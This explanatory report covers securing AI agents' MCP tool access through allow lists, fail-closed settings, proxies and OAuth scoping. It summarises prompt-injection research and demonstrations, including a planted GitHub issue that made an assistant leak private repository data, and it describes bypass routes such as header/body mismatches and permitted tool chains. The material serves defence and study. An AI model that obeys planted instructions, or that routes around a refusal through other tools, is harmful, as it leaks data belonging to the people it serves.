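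After a refusal, the client receives an error and may pass it to the model, which might then try another permitted tool to reach the same goal. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to prioritise reviewing incidents in which an agent triggers a guardrail. Repeated refusals could be an early sign of prompt injection, or they could mean that the allow list lacks a tool staff need.

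The log should include permitted calls as well. Bhatt's minimum for Maryland is the time, the tool and the outcome, but an investigator with only those details could not tell apart lookups of record 1180 and record 2291. The NSA asks for the exact parameters, which would identify the record. Such logs may contain private data, so the organisation has to protect them.

### Opening an outbound connection

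A server can also make its own connections, for example to a company's cloud service. MCP does not control this traffic, so a proxy or firewall has to. It checks each request's destination and type against a list of permitted ones and blocks everything else. The network should have no other route out, so that traffic stops if the proxy fails. The NSA names Squid and tinyproxy as standard programs that can do this, and suggests data loss prevention software as an alternative.

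Checking where a server sends data limits data theft by a malicious or altered server. The check still works if the server's code changes but its description doesn't, because the proxy examines where the data goes rather than how the tool is described. It cannot stop a leak through a permitted destination. For example, an email server needs to send email, and a proxy that checks only addresses can't detect whether a message contains the wrong record.

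A local server still needs this control. Bhatt excludes a local server from Maryland's lightest authentication tier if it contacts any remote service on the user's behalf, even when it does some of its work locally.

### When the check cannot run

A control "fails closed" if it refuses requests when it can't run properly, and "fails open" if it permits them. Deny-by-default controls must fail closed, since an attacker could otherwise get past a list by making it unavailable. GitHub's server lists block a malformed or unverifiable configuration, and where several policies apply, a server must pass all of them. The coding agent Amp blocks every MCP server if it can't reach the organisation's registry, according to Amp's *MCP Registry Allowlist*.

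Claude Code's default is less strict. If it can't fetch the organisation's settings at startup, it generally uses the copy from the last successful fetch. This keeps most restrictions in force but could also preserve a permission an administrator has since removed. On a machine with no saved copy, Claude Code starts without those settings and displays a warning in interactive sessions. Any policy installed on the device still applies.

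Administrators can choose a stricter setting that makes Claude Code exit if the fetch fails. Anthropic warns that developers then can't start the program when its server is unreachable. To protect the first launch, the strict setting must already be on the machine, because a setting delivered with the organisation's policy has no effect if the policy never arrives. Anthropic can also require the settings for some business accounts.

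An empty allow list can permit servers instead of blocking them. In Claude Code, an empty list blocks all servers except the organisation's own and some built-in ones, while a missing list permits everything. In Cline, another coding assistant, neither an empty list nor a missing one restricts local servers, so an administrator who emptied the list to block them would remove the restriction instead. Administrators can find such mistakes by trying to connect an unlisted server after each change.

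### Three permitted tools in the city office

The city office's assistant has 14 tools available, but the office puts only the three needed to answer a ticket on its allow list. The procedure blocks the other 11: five on the ticket tracker, four on the records database and two on the email server.

Deny-by-default takes away many of an attacker's options. If one of the 11 tools deletes records, an attacker can't delete a record by writing the request into a ticket, even if the model complies. If another sends email to any address, the attacker can't use it to send records to a stranger. A fourth server with its own `records_lookup` would not load.

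The request for record 2291 still succeeds:

| Check | Look up record 1180 | Look up record 2291 | Delete a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caller is the office's assistant | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Records server is on the allow list | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tool is on the allow list | Yes | Yes | No |
| Definition matches the stored hash | Yes | Yes | No stored hash |
| Result | Permit | Permit | Refuse |

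The two lookups have the same caller, server, tool and version, so the procedure permits both. The assistant then includes the second record in its reply. The reply is also permitted, because the reply tool and the connection to the mail service are both on the list, and it goes to the person who planted the sentence. Every check works as designed, but the office still discloses a record it should have kept private. To prevent that, the office would need to use scoping to limit which records the assistant can request for this resident.

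### What strict lists cost

Strict allow lists restrict dynamic tool discovery, which the NSA calls "a hallmark of MCP flexibility" while urging caution. Normally a developer can add a tool to a server without changing the host. With a strict list, the host can still discover the new tool, but nobody can use it until a reviewer approves it.

Pinning adds to the work because the hash changes with any edit, harmless or malicious. If a developer corrects a spelling mistake in the description of `records_lookup`, the office's assistant loses access to records until someone reviews the correction. If updates are frequent, reviewers could start approving them without reading them, and the stored hash would then match a description that nobody had checked.

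When a new policy blocks a server in Claude Code, the server disappears from the user's list without warning. Users may not understand why, so Anthropic advises administrators to tell staff in advance. Employees who wait a long time for approval may also look for a way around the allowlist.

Broader entries reduce this burden but weaken security. Claude Code accepts wildcards, so an organisation can permit every server under its own internal domain with one entry. Anyone who can set up a server on that domain can then get it past the list without separate approval. An organisation could instead vary the rule with the data. It might allow discovery on a server that only provides public weather forecasts, and require individual approval and pinning for every tool that reads private records or sends anything outside the organisation.

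## How well does deny-by-default hold in practice?

In published tests, rules that code enforces outside the model stop most attacks that need a forbidden action. They are much less effective against attacks that use only permitted actions, such as the lookup of record 2291. Researchers ran these tests on benchmarks or on their own machines. None compared security incidents at organisations before and after adopting deny-by-default, so the results don't show how many real incidents it prevents.

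### Tests of Progent and CaMeL

Progent and CaMeL are research systems that use ordinary code to check an agent's tool calls. Progent refuses any call that matches none of its rules. The rules can restrict a call's arguments as well as the tool's name, for instance by permitting chat messages to one recipient only. A language model writes the rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more (Shi, He and colleagues, *Progent*, 2025). Code then checks whether a change would permit calls that the old rules refused. Such changes need approval, while changes that only remove permissions take effect at once.

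CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues designed in 2025, controls where data can go. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) describes how it divides the work between two models. One plans the task from the user's request, and the other reads untrusted material, such as emails. The system labels each piece of data with its origin, and code checks the labels before every tool call. Text in a ticket can therefore supply a value the plan needs, such as a record number, but it can't add a step to the plan.

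Most tests of the two systems use AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent works with simulated email, banking, travel and chat tools. It has 97 legitimate tasks and 629 attack cases, in which a tool returns text with a planted instruction. Shi and colleagues tested their own system on AgentDojo and on a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench. *SecureClaw* (2026), which proposes a rival defence, reports a rerun of both systems on AgentDojo. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) added an adaptive attacker that uses a language model to rewrite the planted text over six rounds, based only on whether earlier versions worked and without information about which defence is in use.

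| Defence and benchmark | Tested by | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed | Did the attacker adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, AgentDojo | Shi and colleagues | 39.9% without it, 1.0% with it | About the same with and without it | Only in a separate test |
| Progent, Agent Security Bench | Shi and colleagues | 70.3% without it, 3.9% with it | About the same with and without it | No |
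| Progent, AgentDojo | Ma and colleagues | 52.4% without it, 7.7% with it | Up to 7 percentage points fewer with it | Yes, without knowing the defence |
| Progent, AgentDojo | *SecureClaw* | At least 20 of 629 with it | 59 of 97 | No |
| CaMeL, AgentDojo | *SecureClaw* | 0 of 629 with it | 29 of 97 | No |

Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o agents in their main tests, and Ma and colleagues' 7.7% is for GPT-4o-mini. OpenAI has since superseded both models. Newer models often resist simple planted instructions even without a defence. In Ma and colleagues' tests, AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded against an undefended Claude Haiku 4.5 agent in only 0.3% of cases. The large drops in the table therefore probably overstate what Progent would add to a newer model facing the same attacks. Progent's code still refuses a forbidden call whichever model requests it.

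A defence can score well on standard attacks by recognising familiar wording, so it also needs testing against attacks that adapt to it. PIGuard, a filter that looks for planted instructions in text, stopped every standard attack on the GPT-4o-mini agent but let 28.0% through once the attacker adapted. Progent did better because its rules check the tool call rather than the text that led to it. Shi and colleagues also tried three attacks aimed at Progent itself, including text urging the rule-writing model to permit every tool, but these raised the attack success rate only marginally.

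A better-informed attacker might still do more damage. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (June 2026) calls for tests in which the attacker knows the exact policy and optimises the attack against it. According to the paper, nobody knew at the time whether systems such as Progent and CaMeL would withstand such attacks.

In Shi and colleagues' main tests, the simulated user approved every proposed change to the rules. When a careful human reviewed the changes instead, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded, and only 6% of the proposed changes needed approval. On Agent Security Bench, most of the successful attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled legitimate ones, and the model that wrote the rules had permitted them. Handwritten rules stopped these attacks.

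Progent combines default refusal with limits on arguments, so its results don't show what a plain list of tool names would achieve. Shi and colleagues also tested a simpler filter that gives some indication. It removes every tool that a model considers unnecessary for the task but places no limits on the remaining tools. The filter stopped fewer attacks than Progent and blocked more legitimate work, because it could only permit a tool for every purpose or remove it. The researchers then moved AgentDojo's tools onto MCP servers and connected three existing agent products and frameworks. With Progent in place, about 1% of attacks succeeded there as well.

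CaMeL stopped every attack in the rerun, but the agent completed only half as many legitimate tasks as with Progent. Tallam and Miller report a much higher completion rate for CaMeL on AgentDojo, 67%, and differences in set-up may explain part of the gap. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), CaMeL's planning model has to write code for reading a tool's output before seeing any, so it needs to know the format in advance. AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions omit the format, and researchers had to add it to get reasonable results. Ma and colleagues found that CaMeL was the most effective of their ten defences overall, but on four of five models it reduced the completion of legitimate tasks more than any other.

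An agent can still complete its task after a defence blocks a call. In a pilot study in *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), a defence blocked something during 24 attack runs, and the agent completed its legitimate task in all of them. The malicious actions were unnecessary for those tasks. In two other runs, a defence blocked a legitimate upload that the task required, and the agent failed both times.

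### Tests of gateways

A gateway does not provide deny-by-default unless somebody configures rules for it. *GatewayBench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared seven MCP gateways in their default configurations, using agents based on GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4. Each agent received 150 legitimate tasks and 300 attack tasks from an existing collection. Half of the attack tasks had the malicious instruction in the user's prompt, and the other half had it in a tool or in data that a tool returned. The researchers did not adapt the attacks to each gateway and ran each task once.

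Four of the gateways show the model every available tool, while the other three let it search for the tools it needs. With GPT-5.4, attacks planted in tools or data succeeded in 47.2% of cases on average when the gateway showed every tool, and in 30.9% when the model had to search. Agents completed a similar share of legitimate tasks either way (87.2% and 85.1%). Nearly all of the reduction was in attacks planted in the tools themselves, because a model that searches is less likely to read a malicious tool's text. An allow list that hides unneeded tools should help for the same reason. It would not stop attacks in the data that permitted tools return, and the search gateways did no better than the others against those.

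A low attack success rate can also mean that the agent isn't working. With the older GPT-5.1 in the same agent software, the search gateways cut the attack success rate from 60.5% to 19.6%, but the completion rate for legitimate tasks also fell, from 75.3% to 47.5%. With one of these gateways, Enkrypt, the agent completed only 23.3% of legitimate tasks. Zheng and colleagues attribute Enkrypt's low attack success rate to this general failure, since an agent that can't carry out the user's instructions usually can't carry out an attacker's either.

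*From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) reports a test of specific checks at an MCP gateway and server, such as whether the caller owned the requested resource and whether a one-time approval had already been used. The checks prevented all 18 attacks and allowed all 25 legitimate tasks. A blanket policy of declining requests did worse, allowing 14 legitimate tasks and three attacks, with one further trial inconclusive. Because the attacks broke the same conditions that the specific checks enforce, the results show that those checks worked as designed, but not how they would handle an attack their designers had not considered.

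### Rules that allow too much

When an attack succeeds despite deny-by-default, a rule may have allowed too much, the rule may have gone unenforced, or the attacker may have bypassed the check. An administrator needs to know which happened, because stricter rules don't help if no program enforces them.

Tools that are harmless on their own can cause harm when combined. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, gives the example of a database query followed by an email that sends confidential records to someone who should not have them. The city office's assistant does the same with record 2291, using only calls on the allow list.

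In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) studied how easily an attacker could build such chains from public MCP servers. They collected 12,230 tools from 1,360 servers and looked for ones that bring in outside text, read private data or send data out. They used language models to pick likely candidates from the tools' descriptions and ran those candidates in a real host application. Three people reviewed the results. The researchers confirmed that 1,062 tools (8.7%) had at least one of these abilities and that 370 servers (27.2%) offered at least one such tool.

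These figures show how common the tools an attack could use are, not how many servers have a flaw, because a tool that reads email or fetches a web page isn't faulty. To test whether such tools could be combined in an attack, Zhao and colleagues built ten chains of them and ran each one ten times in the coding assistant Cursor, which they had set to run tools without asking the user. In a typical run, the user asked for a web page, and the page contained instructions to collect private data and send it to the attacker. Nine of the ten chains leaked data at least once, and 36 of the 100 runs succeeded. The chain that never worked combined unrelated functions, including one for work plans and one for naming music collections.

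Results varied widely by model. Zhao and colleagues tried one chain with seven models and five host applications, using three fixed styles of planted text. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every attempt, while DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked data in most runs. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Because the planted text was not adapted to the models' responses, the results don't show that GPT-5 would resist a persistent attacker.

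An allow list can break a chain by leaving out one of its links, such as every tool that sends data outside the organisation, but only if the task doesn't need that link. The city office's assistant has to read a resident's ticket, look up a private record and send a reply, so its three permitted tools form a complete chain.

Zhao and colleagues therefore argue for controls on data flow as well as on individual tools. They recommend keeping outside text separate from the instructions that drive tool calls, and monitoring sequences of calls for suspicious combinations. CaMeL provides the separation. In the city office example, its planning model would fix the steps before any part of the system read the ticket, so the planted sentence could not add a second lookup.

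The record number would still come from the ticket, so a resident who gave 2291 as their own record number could redirect the one lookup in the plan. Under the strict default that Tallam and Miller describe, CaMeL refuses any call whose arguments contain untrusted data. This would block both the lookup of record 2291 and the legitimate lookup of record 1180.

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) measures attacks that plant misleading data instead of instructions. Planted instructions succeeded in at most 0.7% of cases, even without a defence, a low rate that the paper attributes to better-trained models. Planted data succeeded in 22.2% to 50.0% of cases against every defence except CaMeL's strict mode, which stopped all of these attacks. CaMeL's normal mode let 23.1% through. Models that have learned to ignore suspicious commands can evidently still act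 on false information, which a rule that checks only the tool's name cannot detect.

Data-flow controls also take work to maintain. Each tool in CaMeL needs its own policy function. Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, warn that an organisation with hundreds of interfaces could end up with inconsistent rules. They also point out that CaMeL does not inherently block indirect leaks. For example, if a program repeats a harmless request a secret number of times, anyone who can read the access log can learn the number.

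A rule may also check too little of a permitted call. In a separate test, *Where Agent Defenses Fail* applied a policy to 22 constructed actions. The policy permitted all 14 legitimate actions and refused all six prohibited ones, but it missed both actions chosen to probe its blind spots. One weakness was that a rule checked a message's destination but not its contents.

Rules that were right when written can later become too permissive. A project may end while its server stays on the allow list, or an assistant may keep access that it needed only for an earlier job. The tests above used rules written for each experiment, so they don't measure this problem. Progent can revise its rules during a task, but *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that text an attacker plants in a tool's result may cause these updates to loosen the rules. The approval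 step that Shi and colleagues describe addresses this risk, provided the person approving the change understands it.

### Rules that nothing applies

In Invariant Labs' WhatsApp demonstration, a malicious server changed its tool description after installation. The attack worked because nothing compared the new description with the one the user had accepted. An allow list of servers would not have helped if it included both the malicious server and the WhatsApp server, because the malicious server's identity stayed the same. The demonstration shows that the attack is possible but gives no success rate.

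The rules also don't apply to calls that bypass the checking program. Progent can run as a proxy between an agent and its MCP servers, so users can add it without changing the agent's code. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the proxy can't protect functions built into the agent. A coding assistant with its own command for reading files could therefore read a file that the proxy would have refused to open through MCP. Developers can avoid this by building Progent into the agent, but users of a finished product may not be able to.

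Cached decisions can delay the effect of a new rule. To save time, a gateway might store its answer to a request and reuse it for later requests of the same kind. If the city office then withdrew the assistant's access to the records database, the gateway would keep permitting lookups until the stored answer expired. None of the tests above measures how often this happens. A gateway can avoid the problem by deleting its stored answers whenever an administrator changes the rules.

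### Checks that attackers get around

When two servers offer tools with the same name, such as `records_lookup`, a check on the name alone can permit the wrong one. In Zheng and colleagues' comparison, all four gateways that show the model every tool prefix each name with a server identifier, so an administrator can permit just one of the two. The researchers did not measure how often attackers succeed through duplicate names.

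Outbound filters can have gaps too. DNS filtering restricts which domain names a program can look up, but it doesn't stop the program from connecting directly to an IP address, so a deployment also has to check the connection itself.

The July 2026 revision of MCP created another possible way around a check. Remote requests now give the method and the tool's name in both the HTTP headers and the message body. Before the release, *The New MCP Specification*, by Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri of the internet security company Akamai, warned that an attacker could make the two differ. In the city office, the header might name `records_lookup` while the body named a tool that deletes records. A gateway that read only the header would permit the request, and a server that read only the body would delete the record.

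According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the protocol requires a server that processes the body to reject a request if the header and body don't match. The gateway therefore depends on the server's check, which a careless developer might omit. The attacker also needs some control over the client, since the client writes both the header and the body. A sentence planted in a ticket would not normally be enough, but somebody with a stolen token and their own software could try it. Zavodchik and colleagues describe the risk but do not report an attack that used it.

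Gateway developers have suggested how to use the headers safely. In a July post, the open-source gateway project agentgateway (2026) argued that headers are suitable for directing traffic but not for deciding what to permit. Tigera's *The New MCP Headers Are a Gift to Gateways* is less restrictive. It says a gateway can safely refuse a request based on the header alone, since a server that follows the protocol would reject any mismatch anyway, but should also read the body before permitting a sensitive call. Both organisations have products to promote, but their advice follows from the fact that the server acts on the body.

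Reading the body also lets the gateway check the arguments, such as the record number. The July revision lets a server's developer have selected arguments copied into headers, where a gateway can check them more quickly. Zavodchik and colleagues warn that every proxy and logging system along the route can then see those values. If the city office's developer had the record number copied into a header, for example, it would appear in any log that stores the headers.

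## How is an agent's access limited to its task, and how much does that prevent?

Scoping limits a permission to what a task needs. The city office's allow list lets its assistant look up any record, including record 2291. A scoped permission could cover only record 1180, and the records database would then refuse a lookup of record 2291 even if a planted sentence had led the model to request it. But someone has to write that permission, often before anyone knows what the task will require.

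### Five ways to narrow a permission

An organisation can narrow a permission by operation, resource, recipient, time and the user on whose behalf the agent acts. For the resident's ticket, the limits could look like this:

| Dimension | Broad permission | Permission for this ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Read, change and delete records | Read a record |
| Resource | Every record in the database | Record 1180 |
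| Recipient | Any email address | The ticket's author |
| Time | Until someone revokes it | Ten minutes |
| User | Anyone who can use the assistant | The employee who asked for the reply |

No single server can check all of these limits. The records database can check the operation, the record, the expiry time and the user, but it can't detect where the assistant sends the result. The email server has to enforce the limit on recipients, for example by taking the author's address from the ticket tracker instead of accepting one from the model.

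When limiting an agent's access, it is easy to overlook the permissions of the user instructing it. In an invented scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an agent that installs software patches has broad write access to company devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow this, even though the insider isn't in the privileged IT group. Checking the insider's permissions would have prevented the deletion.

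An agent with all of the user's permissions can have more access than its task needs. Bhatt warns that an agent working through MCP acts with the full authority of the logged-in user, so an assistant helping a senior official could reach everything the official can. It is safer to allow only actions that the user is permitted to take and that the task requires.

### How a client obtains a token

MCP's authorisation procedure for remote servers uses OAuth, a standard that lets a program act for a user without learning the user's password. An authorisation server, which may be separate from the MCP server, asks the user for approval and issues an access token. This bearer token carries permissions called scopes, written as short strings such as `files:read`.

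Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), which belongs to the July revision, a client obtains a token in six steps:

1. The client sends the MCP server a request without a token. The server refuses it with HTTP status 401 and tells the client where to find its metadata. It should also name the scopes that the request needs.
2. The client reads the metadata, finds the authorisation server and, if it has no client identifier there yet, obtains one.
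3. The client creates a one-time secret and opens the authorisation server's page in the user's browser. Its request names the scopes it wants and the MCP server it wants to use, and includes a value derived from the secret.
4. The user approves, and the authorisation server returns a code through the browser.
5. The client checks which authorisation server sent the reply, then exchanges the code and the secret for an access token.
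6. The client includes the token in every request, and the MCP server validates it before acting.

An attacker who intercepts the code on its way through the browser can't exchange it without the secret. The client must stop if the authorisation server doesn't support this protection. The check in step 5 defends against a malicious authorisation server that tries to collect a code issued by an honest one. This check is weaker because authorisation servers are only advised (SHOULD) to identify themselves in the reply, and the client continues if a server neither identifies itself nor advertises that it will.

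### Why a token works at only one server

The client has to name the MCP server's address in its requests to the authorisation server, and the MCP server must reject any token that wasn't issued for it. If an attacker took the assistant's token for the ticket tracker from a log, the records database would refuse it.

The Model Context Protocol specification acknowledges that tokens are tied to a particular MCP server only if the authorisation server supports this feature, although clients must send the MCP server's address either way. If the authorisation server ignores the address, a compliant MCP server must reject the token unless it can confirm in some other way that the token was meant for it, but a careless server might accept the token anyway.

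Many MCP servers pass requests on to another company's service. The specification forbids such a server from forwarding the client's token and requires it to use a separate token for the other service. The Model Context Protocol maintainers give several reasons. The other service might trust a forwarded token, assuming the MCP server had checked it, and its logs could show the wrong source for the request. If the same token worked directly with the other service, a client could bypass the MCP server's rate limits and request checks. Someone with a stolen token could also extract data through an MCP server that doesn't validate tokens.

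The separate token needs its own limits. If the city office's records server accepted a token for record 1180 but queried its database with an administrator's token, the narrow scope would protect the office only as long as the server's code enforced it.

### How a client gets more permission

If a client attempts an operation that its token doesn't cover, the server should respond with HTTP status 403 and name the scopes the operation needs. The client then asks for a new token and retries the request, but no more than a few times. The specification calls this "step-up" authorisation. Clients that act for a user SHOULD attempt it, while clients that act on their own behalf may give up instead.

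When a client asks for the new token, it requests its earlier scopes along with the new ones, so it doesn't lose a permission it still needs. The procedure doesn't remove scopes the client no longer needs. An assistant that kept adding scopes as it answered tickets could end the day with access to every record it had touched. *MCP-38* describes a similar pattern over a longer period, in which servers request more scopes for new features and keep them after the features are removed.

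A client can also receive too much access at the start. If the server's first refusal doesn't name any scopes, the client should request every scope in the server's published list. The Model Context Protocol maintainers explain that general-purpose clients rarely know enough about a service to choose scopes, so the user and the authorisation server decide. The maintainers intend the list to contain only the scopes for basic functions, but list publishing every possible scope as a common mistake. If a server makes that mistake, the client could get a token for all files, databases and administrative functions, and anybody who found the token in a log could use it to access all of them.

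When a server requests more scopes, it can list only those the operation needs, but the maintainers recommend adding related scopes that users commonly need together. They accept some excess access in return for fewer interruptions.

### What stays optional

MCP does not require authorisation. Remote implementations that support it SHOULD follow the procedure above, but local servers SHOULD NOT, because they take their credentials from settings on the computer. The procedure requires naming the MCP server and checking that a token was issued for it, but only recommends using short-lived access tokens and requesting the fewest necessary scopes.

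Developers also choose what each scope covers. The specification lets a server work out the required scopes from a request's arguments, so the city office's database could require a separate scope for each record. But a developer could instead define one scope, `records:read`, for all of them, and the assistant could then look up record 2291 with a valid token. The maintainers warn that a server should not treat the scopes in a token as sufficient, and should also apply its own authorisation rules.

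### What the security agencies add

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend stricter limits than the protocol on how long access lasts. They advise using credentials that expire with the job, issuing credentials for high-impact actions only when needed, and revoking extra rights as soon as a sub-task ends. An MCP client that keeps adding scopes to its token would not follow this advice. The office could follow it by starting each ticket with a new, minimal token and revoking the old one.

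One of the agencies' scenarios shows why they want a fresh check on every request. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks these permissions only at deployment. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because the actions come from a trusted agent. A fresh check would help only if its policy were narrower than the original grant, because a policy that still let the agent approve any payment would also allow the attacker's payments.

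The agencies bar agents from changing their own privileges, and from passing privileges to another agent without approval, an expiry time and a record of who granted what. In MCP terms, an agent may trigger a request for more scopes but must not be able to approve it. This could be hard to guarantee when the agent controls the user's browser. Bhatt warns that such agents can act on any site where the user is logged in, which might include the page that asks for consent.

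The NSA recommends dividing tools and models into zones by the sensitivity of their data. An organisation could put a weather service in a public zone, and tools that handle health or financial records in a separate zone with explicit access controls. If no agent works in both zones, text planted in public data can't steer an agent that holds sensitive records.

The city office's task crosses that boundary, because the ticket comes from the public and the record is private. The office could use one agent to read the ticket and pass on only a record number, and another to look up the record without seeing the ticket's text. The joint guidance supports this arrangement, with strict controls on what one agent passes to the next. A resident could still write 2291 as the record number, so the second agent's permission would need its own limit. The NSA advises organisations to block or restrict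 inputs passed between components if a user may have supplied them. Blocking them would also stop the lookup of record 1180, so the office would have to restrict them, for example by accepting only records linked to the resident's account.

### Maryland's authentication tiers

Maryland ties the type of credential to what a server can do. The state's Office of Security Management assigns each server to a tier, and the agency that requests the server can't choose its own:

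| Tier | Servers | Credential |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Local servers that open no network port and contact no remote service for the user | None |
| 2 | Remote servers whose tools are all explicitly read-only | OAuth preferred; a static key if the vendor doesn't support OAuth |
| 3 | Servers with any tool not marked read-only, and any server that processes confidential or restricted data | OAuth, without exception |

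A static key in Tier 2 must belong to one user and stay in an approved secrets manager. It should work only from listed network addresses where that is feasible, and otherwise must expire within 30 days. The office reviews the exception every year and ends it if the vendor has added OAuth. If a server gains a tool that can write, the office must move it to Tier 3 before anyone uses it.

Bhatt justifies the ban on static keys in Tier 3 by citing the risk of a confused deputy. If an attacker obtains the key to a tool that can write, nothing in the key distinguishes the attacker's use from legitimate use, and the damage may be irreversible. The same is true of a stolen OAuth token, unless a signature binds it to its holder. But an OAuth token can expire soon and carry narrow scopes, so a thief gets less from it. OAuth gives little protection against prompt injection, because the agent then uses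 its own valid token to do what the attacker wants.

The tier determines only how a server authenticates its callers, so a server could satisfy Tier 3 with an OAuth token that gives access to every record. Maryland has a separate rule that every server should have the minimum necessary permissions. The city office's records database would belong in Tier 3 if its records were confidential, even if the assistant could only read them.

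### The GitHub case

In May 2025, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of Invariant Labs demonstrated how a broad permission can expose private data. They connected Claude Desktop, Anthropic's chat application, to GitHub's MCP server (Invariant Labs, *GitHub MCP Exploited*, 2025). The user's account owned a public repository (a store for one project's code and documents) and several private ones. The server works through the user's account, so the assistant could access the private repositories too (heise online, *Attack via GitHub MCP server*).

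The public repository contained a Pacman game. Anyone on GitHub can file an issue, such as a bug report, in a public repository, and the researchers filed one with planted instructions. When the user asked the assistant to look at the repository's open issues, the model, Claude 4 Opus, read the planted text. It then copied data from the private repositories into a pull request, a proposed code change that anyone could read. The data included information about the user's private projects, salary and plan to move to South America.

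Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default. Invariant Labs notes that many users switch to "Always Allow" and stop watching. The researchers showed that the attack was possible with a leading model of the time, but they used demonstration repositories, so the case is not evidence that anyone lost data to it.

A token limited to the Pacman repository would have prevented the leak, because GitHub would have refused the request for private data. The user had asked only about that repository, so the task would still have worked. Read-only access to all repositories would have blocked the pull request, but the private data would still have entered the conversation, and the model could have sent it out through another connected server.

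In his blog post *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison calls the combination behind the attack the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send data out. Limiting the token to one repository removes the access to private data, and making access read-only removes one way to send data out.

Invariant Labs considers token permissions too rigid for agents and prefers to have code enforce a rule during the session. The rule blocks any call that names a different repository or owner from an earlier call. The first call determines the repository, so the user doesn't have to choose one in advance. However, a task that needs two repositories would fail. The company reports no test of the rule, which runs on a product it sells.

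The NSA instead says the broad access let "malicious or compromised tools" copy private content into public repositories. But the tools in the demonstration were genuine and worked as designed, and Invariant Labs stresses that GitHub could not have fixed the problem by patching its server. An organisation that relied on the NSA's description might inspect the server's code, find nothing wrong and leave the same access in place.

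### Confidential notes in record 1180

Suppose the city office issues the narrow permission described above, and the planted sentence still leads the model to request record 2291. The records database checks the number against the permission and refuses the request. If the model tries to send the reply to another address, the email server refuses that too.

Record 1180 might also contain a caseworker's confidential notes, which might name a neighbour who complained about the resident. The ticket could contain an instruction to include the full record in the reply. The assistant would satisfy all five limits, because it would read the right record, within the ten minutes, for the right employee, and send it to the right person, but the resident would still receive the notes.

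To prevent this, the office has to limit what the lookup returns. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) treats this as a separate level of least privilege, at which a system limits how much data a tool returns to the model and removes sensitive fields. The database should remove the notes before the model receives the record, because the model could otherwise include them in its reply. This is easy if the notes have their own field. If caseworkers type them into a general description, software would have to recognise which sentences are confidential, and it could miss some. Where the assistant needs the notes to answer the question, an employee should read the reply before it goes out.

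### What researchers have measured

There is less evidence about excess permissions in MCP than the warnings suggest. *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (2025) examined which resources 2,562 MCP applications could access, and described itself as the first large study of its kind. Bhatt, probably citing the same study, reports that many of more than 2,500 MCP plugins had broad access to files, the network and the command line all at once, but gives no percentage. Broad access is not always excessive, since a backup program may need to read every file. To measure excess access, researchers have to know what each task requires.

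*PRISM* (2026) tries to determine which tools a task needs by withholding tools from an agent and measuring how much its chance of completing the task falls. It trains a model on these trials to predict which tools are needed, so it doesn't have to test every combination. It then groups similar tasks into roles and gives each role a reduced set of permissions.

The method cut the permissions per role by 78.3%, and agents completed 78.2% of their tasks. It reduced the "blast radius", a measure of how far the damage from a hijacked agent could spread, from 100% with full permissions to 15.9%. Its predictions of which tools were necessary were right 88.7% of the time. A wrong prediction could deny an agent a tool it needs or leave it with one it doesn't need.

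These results concern access to tools. An agent whose role includes `records_lookup` could still look up record 2291, so the method also needs limits on arguments. Progent does restrict arguments, so its tests are better evidence for that kind of scoping.

Such systems are hard to compare because researchers don't agree on what to measure. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that tests should report wrongly refused requests, delays and the burden on users, as well as the attacks prevented.

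### Who writes the permission?

The GitHub user named the repository in the request, so software could have used the request to limit access to that repository. The city office's employee only asks the assistant to answer a ticket. The record number is in the ticket, which the assistant has to read first and which an attacker may have written. If the office grants access to whatever record the ticket mentions, a resident can obtain record 2291 by mentioning it in a ticket.

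Under MCP's approach, the client starts with few scopes and adds more during the task. When the assistant requests record 2291, the database could return the name of the missing scope, and the client would ask the employee to approve it. An employee who understands the request can refuse it, but one who has already approved a record for each of the day's tickets may approve this one out of habit. The new token would then cover both records. If the office defined one scope for all records, the employee wouldn't see which record the assistant had requested.

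A language model can turn a user's request into a narrower permission. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) argues that ordinary scopes cover a type of action, such as looking up records, when they should cover a specific action, such as looking up record 1180. Its proposed system, PAuth, uses a language model once, at registration, to translate ordinary language into a restricted format. Code then applies fixed rules to each call, so planted text can't influence the check itself.

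The translation can still be wrong. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that a task may be ambiguous and that a manipulated prompt could request broader permission than the user intended. Progent's approval step could catch an update that permits too much, but only if the reviewer reads each proposed change.

Even someone who understands a task perfectly may not find a single narrowest permission for it, because two scopes can each be sufficient while neither contains the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) studied Google's catalogue of 517 programming interfaces, which lists the scopes that authorise each operation. Any one of an operation's listed scopes is enough, and where there are several, Google leaves the choice to the developer.

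In the city office, for example, the assistant could handle the ticket with a scope that lets it read whole records from one department, or with one that lets it read only names and addresses from every department. Which is safer depends on whether the office is more worried about confidential notes or about the number of people affected, so software can't choose the safer scope by counting permissions. MiniScope, a system that selects OAuth scopes automatically, chooses using a weight for each permission, which someone has to set.

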